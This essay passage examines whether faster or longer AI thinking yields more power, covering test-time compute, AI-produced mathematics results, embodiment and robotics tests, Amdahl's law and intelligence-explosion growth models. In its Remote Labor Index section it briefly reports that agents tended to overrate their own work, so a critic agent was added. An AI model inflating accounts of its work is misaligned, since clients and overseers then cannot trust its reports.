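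Checking a proof can also take a long time. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected another that the company had been confident in. Writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean removes most of this difficulty because a computer can check every step, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

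### What longer thinking has bought machines

Games were the first field in which researchers carefully measured how skill depends on thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and let them search ahead before choosing a move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut the search by a factor of about fifteen without making the program weaker. Over a wide range, a less well-trained program could match a better-trained one by thinking for longer. Hex is an easy case, because the rules let a program simulate the consequences of any move perfectly and find out who won.

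Language models have since shown similar gains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company's first reasoning model thought for seconds, a later research tool for minutes, and, by July 2025, a new experimental model for hours. His colleague Sheryl Hsu says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that the increase from minutes to hours gave "surprising gains" on an internal test and made a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem possible. The team had also trained the model by rewarding good work, so the gold-medal score that followed does not measure the effect of thinking time alone.

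Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to doing that in *s1* (2025). When their model was about to finish, they could replace the ending with the word "Wait", which made it continue. This raised its score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or about two more right answers, without changing its weights. Forcing the model to continue too many times could send it into repetitive loops, much as Vinge predicted for a mind that does not grow.

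Repeated attempts have produced larger gains where a computer can check the results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix bugs in real software and used automatic tests to check its fixes. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The chances must therefore have been very uneven, with many bugs that the model had almost no chance of fixing.

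In the same study, extra attempts helped much less when the system had no reliable way to check answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model found the right answer at least once for 83% of problems in 100 attempts, and for 98% in 10,000. But when the researchers used voting or another model to choose one answer, the same increase in attempts raised the best method's score only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods could not reliably pick out the right answers.

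Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added. Claude models became more distracted by these numbers as they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's models were less distracted but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. Other tasks involved predicting a number from several facts, and with more reasoning some models moved from a sensible starting assumption to a misleading pattern. The tasks were designed to elicit such failures, and newer models may avoid these particular errors, but the results show that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

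Extra time doesn't help a model that stops early because it predicts failure, and by 2026 users were writing prompts to keep models working. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that told a model to divide its work among up to 64 agents and spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The prompt also told the model not to dismiss the problem just because people had failed to solve it.

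### Quick people and clever people

People who respond faster on simple tests of mental speed tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the relationship seems too weak for speed to be most of what intelligence consists of. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (2008), a review by Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon of 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants, found an average correlation of only about 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

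The link between speed and intelligence can reverse on hard problems. Michael Schirner and colleagues, in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023), studied 650 people who had taken intelligence tests and had brain scans. Those with higher scores were quicker on easy problems but slower on difficult ones. To find out why, the researchers built a computer model of each person's brain network. In the models, networks with better synchronised regions delayed decisions for longer while evidence accumulated, and less synchronised networks were more likely to decide too early.

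Greater ability may partly explain why some people spend longer on a puzzle. Someone with a promising idea has a reason to keep working, while someone without one may guess and move on. The findings therefore do not show that slowness makes people clever. Differences between people also cannot show what would happen if one person's brain ran twice as fast and was otherwise unchanged. That person could presumably do the same careful thinking in half the time. The findings are evidence against treating speed as intelligence, but not against the value of having more time to think.

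### The mathematics of late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by one unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

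Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that three hours of thinking uses between 1 and 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. This rules out swarms of ten thousand agents for the typical result, but it is still as much text as eight to 150 long books. The model made progress on just over 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If each failure also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for every problem in the release.

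Three of the results from that month show what better methods can do that faster hardware cannot. The first is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. This illustrates Walsh's argument that no hardware improvement can keep up with some kinds of problem.

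Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. A better method might reduce c, but its running time would still grow exponentially. In late October, OpenAI's AI disproved the hypothesis, and Anthropic then released its own disproof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time as about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), apart from constants and smaller factors. This exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but the practical gain is negligible. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of n. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat the one that practical 3-SAT programs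 already use.

The second result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. OpenAI's model reduced it to n^2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is a thousand times fewer steps than the school method, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the new method uses "a completely different approach" from the earlier records. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. But Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's AI also proved in November that no method can have an exponent below 2.25, so even a much faster mind could not find one.

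The third is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough. In a typical version, some solution satisfies 99% of the constraints, yet finding one that satisfies even 1% is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Human researchers had come close. Dor Minzer of MIT, who had spent seven years on related questions, had proved a weaker, related statement with two doctoral students. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they rushed out a 95-page paper in three days after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

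### New ideas or a long search?

Whether these results came from better ideas or a longer search depends partly on what counts as a new idea. One of the strongest descriptions of novelty came from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. In messages quoted by Aaronson, her husband, she said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information so that errors can be detected) and compared it to something made by aliens. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and thought a proof with a more natural code might still exist.

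An original mind might produce a bizarre construction, but so might a long search by a system with no preference for elegance, so the bizarreness alone doesn't settle which explanation is right. Huxiu reports that Minzer's students had also used a new code for their weaker theorem, which suggests that the subject was ready for this kind of advance.

Experts made more modest claims about an earlier result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model did not invent anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Both can be true,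 because familiar tools can be new to a problem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that the belief that the conjecture was true had probably limited human progress. If so, the model succeeded partly by pursuing a possibility that people had not.

Searching for counterexamples explains only some of the later results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in October, and most of the rest are general proofs. One of these proofs greatly narrowed the possibilities left open by the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers, before AI helped complete a full proof in November. Leech and colleagues call the October result unprecedented if true, but note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI did not obtain the result by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues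 infer that it took far more than three hours.

Inventing a new branch of mathematics would be a higher standard than solving a known problem. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Noam Brown said after OpenAI's summer results that the company's model, Astra, was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. He also said it had so far failed on other major problems. That last claim was soon out of date, but solving a famous problem does not contradict the rest of his remark.

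People soon simplified some of the machines' work. Within two days of the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers had posted simpler versions, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could evidently understand the central idea once it had been found. This is common in mathematics, because recognising a good idea is easier than having one, and it does not show that people would have found this one with more time.

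The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly. Fortnow still believes a proof requires new techniques that current AI won't come up with on its own. But he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, let alone finding them, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

An experiment could distinguish better thinking from longer thinking more directly than opinions about style can. After the May result, a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective proposed giving an earlier model the same problem and the same search budget. A company could try this with the October problems that have machine-checked proofs. If the earlier model solved them too, but needed ten times as many attempts, the newer model's advantage would be efficiency, and more computation could have produced the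 same results sooner. If the earlier model never succeeded, however long it worked, the newer model would have a better way of thinking. The company could also give the newer model a tenth of the time. If it still solved most of the problems, long search would not be the main reason for its success.

OpenAI would have to publish its failures as well as its successes. When it announced ten earlier results that cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. For the October release, it disclosed the number of problems attempted but published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results.

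Even the full comparison could not prove that the earlier model had no chance of solving a problem. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 failures are good evidence only that the chance is below about 1%. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, that evidence would cost $30,000 to $300,000 per problem. Ruling out a chance of one in ten thousand would cost a hundred times as much.

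## How far does the physical world limit a thinking machine?

The AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 needed almost nothing from the physical world, but curing a disease or loading a dishwasher depends on it. If the embodiment view is correct, a mind without a body will not understand physical things well enough to deal with them. Even a mind that understands them perfectly has to wait for cells to grow and for people to consent. If waiting takes up most of the time, greater intelligence will not bring a proportionate increase in power.

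### What models know about lemons

Language models learn about lemons mostly from what people have written about them. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues investigated how much this leaves out. They asked several language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one survey, 829 people judged qualities such as how pleasant or exciting each word was. In the other, 3,500 people judged how strongly they experienced each thing through each sense, and how much they used their hands, mouth, legs and other parts of the body with it. "Lemon" should score high for taste and low for hearing.

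The models matched people most closely on emotional and other non-physical qualities, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggests that a model might not need all the human senses, because some of them could be enough to cover the range of human experience.

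Text alone also contains more sensory information than one might expect. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models recovered part of the structure of human colour vision from text and gave sensory ratings fairly close to people's. But the paper also repeated two psychology experiments, in which people list the properties of a concept, with 21 models, and found a large and consistent difference between models and people in how they tied abstract concepts to bodily and emotional experience. Two of the models did contain internal features that seemed to correspond to such experience, so a model may represent more of it than its answers show.

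These tests measure whether a model describes the world as people do, not whether it can act in it. Someone blind from birth might give unusual answers about colour and still run a company, while a model could predict everybody's ratings for "bicycle" without being able to ride one.

### Work that needs no hands

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI agents can do in jobs that people do entirely on a computer. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

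In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3%, or 99 projects, in November 2026, and that the best rival models scored about 21%. Some of the progress came from improving the setup in which agents worked. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by the time the best score had reached 15.8%, agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent also criticised each draft, because agents tended to overrate their own work.

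Many of the early failures were crude. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Later failures were harder to spot. GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. Claude Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were flawed.

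The time a project takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for agents. Agents could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. Their success rate did not fall as the human working time rose, so METR's time horizon does not fit this kind of work. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. The automated judge was far too generous because judging a 3D model requires the same software skills that the agents lacked.

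Many of these failures involve looking, listening or noticing how something moves, as the embodiment view would predict. But the score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months even though the agents still had no bodies, so missing senses cannot be a fixed barrier to this work. The index is much less informative about the rest of the economy, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, work with clients or a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. In all of these, a fast worker would often have to wait for something or somebody else.

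### Dishwashers and Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution, which had far longer to refine sight and movement than abstract reasoning. People see and move so well that they do not notice how difficult it is, but they still reason rather badly, so it is easier for a machine to catch up with them at reasoning.

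Engineers connect language models to robots in two main ways. The first is to train the model to produce movements directly, as Google did in 2023 with RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. The second is to show a general model the view from a camera and let it choose where the robot's hand should go, while ordinary software calculates the joint angles. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and gave it some paintbrushes. By the fifth attempt, Astra had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

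Other tests in 2026 required more precise contact with objects. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports how well Astra placed small objects with a robot arm. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog that teams of Anthropic employees had struggled with ten months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models on a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs per task.

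| Test | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Huxiu) | Put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts | Fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20 attempts |
| Robot dog (Ilie and colleagues) | Finished four sensing and programming tasks in under 10 minutes, against three hours for the fastest human team | Knocked a beach ball towards its base with too little control to bring it back |
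| Simulated humanoid (Artificial Analysis) | Walked to the goal without moving a package in every attempt | Left five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry in the washing machine |

The best model on the humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus, which need accurate movements but not a secure grip. The comparison with people is also less one-sided than it looks in the table. The employees could steer the robot dog by hand well enough to bring the ball back, but they too failed to write a program that did it.

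Sometimes a model has the necessary knowledge but does not use it. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest between four general models and specialised robot models. The general models were better at following instructions and judging space, but lost to one of the specialised models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. A test of word ratings could not have revealed this problem, because the model presumably had the knowledge of what handles are for.

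Other failures happen only because the model thinks too slowly. When somebody let Astra control a four-legged robot directly, which required 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model could not keep up. Faster thinking would help directly here, as it would with Dreyfus's ping-pong robot. The physical world can therefore make fast thinking either more or less valuable.

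A model's performance also depends on what it can see. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. Working from camera images, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. These results fit LeCun's argument, that models need sensory data, better than Dreyfus's, that they need a living body. However, each attempt with the camera cost about $5, which is expensive for picking up one object.

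Robots were improving quickly by late 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Two general language models now rank above every system designed for robots. Playground, which sells robot testing, also reports a more than ninefold rise in "relative capabilities". That figure is based on the odds of beating an older system, so it has the same weakness as chess ratings and does not mean that robots are nine times as useful.

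Moravec's paradox still described machines accurately in December 2026, when models that could help prove famous theorems could not reliably load a dishwasher. Its evolutionary explanation is harder to defend as a forecast. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56% of their trials at chores such as folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If data from people makes that much difference, robots can learn some of what evolution produced, just as language models learn from human writing. The paradox also depends partly on the choice of examples, because it leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

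### Amdahl's law

A robot that could load any dishwasher would still have to wait for the wash to finish. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. The relation that people now call Amdahl's law is:

overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 for thinking and 20 for experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.8 days, the experiments still take 20, and the project finishes in 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the experiments would still take 20 days, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

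| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Design took up a tiny share of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design in January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. The US regulator authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Designing it instantly would have brought it forward by two days. Those two days don't include all the thinking involved, because years of earlier research had made such a quick design possible and the factories and trials also took a good deal of thought. But most of the remaining time went on making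 doses, injecting volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

The law assumes that the parts of a job are done one after another and that the size of the job is fixed, but neither is always true. A laboratory with 20 independent one-day experiments can run them all on the same day if it has enough equipment, which reduces the experimental part of the 100-day project from 20 days to one. It cannot do this if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. People who get a faster tool also tend to take on more ambitious work, so they may achieve far more in the same time without finishing any one project much sooner.

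### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He uses economics to consider what else this "country of geniuses" would need. More intelligence may add little to a project that lacks something else, just as another pilot adds nothing to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei calls the gain from a little more intelligence, with everything else unchanged, the "marginal returns to intelligence".

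He lists five things that could be in short supply or could hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can in a chaotic system.
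- **Permission.** Laws, habits and the need not to harm anyone slow many things down.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects AI to eventually get around many of these limits, for instance by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests. He predicts that AI could speed up important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must be repeated and improved a minimum number of times, however intelligent the researcher.

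By Amdahl's law, this prediction of biology going ten times as fast can hold only if delays that nobody can shorten or run in parallel account for no more than about a tenth of the time it takes now. Amodei does not measure that share. He argues indirectly that ingenuity is scarce. A small number of researchers make a large part of the major discoveries, often more than one each, and many discoveries seem to come years late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

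This is reasonable evidence that better thinkers would speed biology up, but it does not establish a factor of ten. Researchers who make several discoveries often have better laboratories and more money as well as better ideas. The delay over CRISPR is also easier to see in hindsight. Biologists in 1990 had thousands of odd findings to pursue, and much of the work that revealed what CRISPR did was experimental.

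### Factories, power and Dyson spheres

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less optimistic about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs arranged around a central steam engine.

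Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that progress depends on how fast experiments can be run. The developer of a self-driving car cannot learn by releasing thousands of untested cars in a city, because that would endanger people. It has to start on a few streets, collect data, improve the car and expand, and more thinking does not remove the need for this caution. They make a similar argument about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Jebari and Lundborg, they think people can do much more than their ancestors could because of technology rather than raw intelligence. On this view, a smarter machine becomes more powerful only to the extent that people let it use tools and institutions.

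Electricity may not be a good precedent for all kinds of AI. A client who receives a finished animation from an agent does not have to rebuild anything, so AI could quickly take over work like that in the Remote Labor Index. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. But freelance projects are the easiest work to separate from an organisation, whereas a hospital ward has to be reorganised within the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most convincing about medicine, transport and government, and least convincing about work done entirely on a computer.

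In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI will become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. They quote the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects AI systems to invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of rapid progress. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI could improve very fast after it automates AI research, but they question the assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such inventions.

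Denain and Ho suggest choosing one technology, defining it exactly, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long the work would take. Such estimates have sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket could reach space on liquid fuel but not on gunpowder, 41 years before one did. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples, and the overall record might be much worse.

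This approach can also produce fast forecasts. The article describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow a millionfold in about a year and a half. Forecasters also don't need to predict what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AI workers at the level of human experts could build something in three years, much cleverer ones could presumably do it at least as fast. If the expert-level workers could not, forecasters could identify the step that stopped them and argue about that instead.

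### Needing fewer experiments

A better thinker might need fewer experiments, though Amdahl's law treats them as fixed. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues gave an example in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 of them, about 5%, stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds, many of them existing drugs. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 compounds it ranked highest stopped the bacterium growing, compared with two of the 63 it ranked lowest.

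At the original rate of 5%, finding 51 successes would have taken about a thousand tests. With the network, it took 99. One of the successes was halicin, which the team used to treat infected mice. The team then had the network search more than 100 million other compounds, tested 23 of them, and found eight that worked against at least one kind of bacterium.

If a better choice of experiments similarly cut the 100-day project's 20 days of experiments to two, and thinking were 100 times as fast, the project would take 2.8 days. That is about 36 times as fast as before, compared with 4.8 times if the experiments still took 20 days. Even halving the number of experiments would help far more than any further increase in the speed of thought.

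The antibiotic case supports this only in part. People had to run the first 2,335 tests in the laboratory before the network could rank any compounds and save further work. A laboratory can also test hundreds of compounds overnight on a single plate, so the network saved less time than it might seem from the figures, though it did save money and make a much larger search possible. Halicin's success in mice did not shorten any later trial in people. Trials in patients are the slowest experiments in medicine, and a better ranking of compounds reduces their number only if fewer drugs fail.

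General models are also beginning to design experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a simulated test in which an AI agent must work out how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent gets the result of one heating experiment and can design only four more, using a simulator that may be wrong about the physics. When the simulator left out something important, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Stronger models can apparently learn more from a few measurements, at least when the material is simulated.

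Choosing good experiments helps a system little if it learns nothing from them, and some models seemed to have this weakness in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models played the same complicated board game repeatedly, with little evidence that they improved with experience. The models that did best in Clark's example are newer and may also do better at the game.

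A laboratory could find out which share dominates by keeping a diary. For each day of a project, it would record what the next step was waiting for, such as an idea, a result, a delivery or a signature. It could then give the same kind of project to a much faster AI and compare the total time. Amdahl's law works backwards here:

p = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − 1/s)

If thinking became 100 times as fast and a laboratory's projects finished three times as fast, thinking would have taken up about 67% of the original project time and other work the rest. This estimate assumes that the other work still takes as long as before, so the laboratory would also have to count its experiments. A fall in their number would mean that better thinking was also reducing the time spent on other work.

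Faster AI should produce research results sooner if thinking is the bottleneck, because laboratories will run short of ideas much less often. If the physical world is the bottleneck, good designs will pile up waiting for equipment, volunteers or approval. In medicine, a useful measure is the time between choosing a compound and approving it as a drug. This is usually many years at present, and Amodei's forecast allows about one.

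## What forecasts of superhuman AI assume

Most forecasts of superhuman AI begin with AI research itself, because it doesn't have to wait for results from patients, as medical research often does. Much of the work is writing and running programs, which AI systems increasingly do too. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress might accelerate even without more chips or staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls a self-sustaining acceleration like this a "software-driven intelligence explosion". Forecasters disagree about how likely it is and about what would be growing so quickly.

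### What each forecast treats as capability

Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), consider AI that can already do research as well as people. As Ord describes their model, the growth from there is in computational efficiency, so the same chips can run more and more artificial researchers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, so the forecasts depend partly on quality of thought. The forecasters now expect full automation of coding three to five years later than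 in their previous model, largely because they expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on the time horizon, and replaces its 33 adjustable numbers with eight. In most of the simpler model's simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, but research output rises only 300- to 3,000-fold.

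Luuk (2026) offers a more sceptical model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treating intelligence as skill at choosing what to test. With probability b, a researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a share q would work, so the chance of a productive choice is b + (1 − b)q. If 1% of the hypotheses would work, a researcher with a b of 0.9 makes a productive choice about 90% of the time, and one with a b of 0.1 does so about 11% of the time. The better researcher is therefore roughly eight times as fast, and would be at most nine times as fast on harder problems, where fewer hypotheses would work.

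Each test also takes a fixed time. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times quicker. But the cap on the advantage follows from Luuk's definition of a perfect chooser, which only picks hypotheses from a list. A real genius might think of a hypothesis that was not on the list or invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital fields, which include much of AI research.

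### The growth equation

Many of the more optimistic models have the same equation at their core:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is whatever the forecaster treats as capability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r determines how much a better system speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which gives the following results.

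| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes 41% longer | About 150 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 20 years |
| 1.5 | Takes 29% less time | About 6.6 years |
| 2 | Takes half the time | Just under 4 years |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 6.8 years from the start if r is 1.5, and four years if r is 2, which reproduces the doubling argument.

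Forecasters derive r from assumptions about research. Several of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. β is positive because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research, L is the available compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. Substituting this for L and holding compute fixed gives r = 1 + λ − β.

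Growth therefore explodes if λ is greater than β. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2 and A goes to infinity. Raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.8, and growth slows down. Two economists could make opposite forecasts even if they disagreed only modestly about how quickly good ideas run out and agreed on everything else.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, as in Davidson's model, the equation describes an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, the result is a collective superintelligence, with more researchers but not cleverer ones. Modelling efficiency is an understandable choice because efficiency has units and intelligence doesn't. Ord adds that the model's result may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but he says that an intelligence explosion still has to be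 modelled.

Tadepalli doubts that labour alone is enough. If large numbers could always make up for low ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

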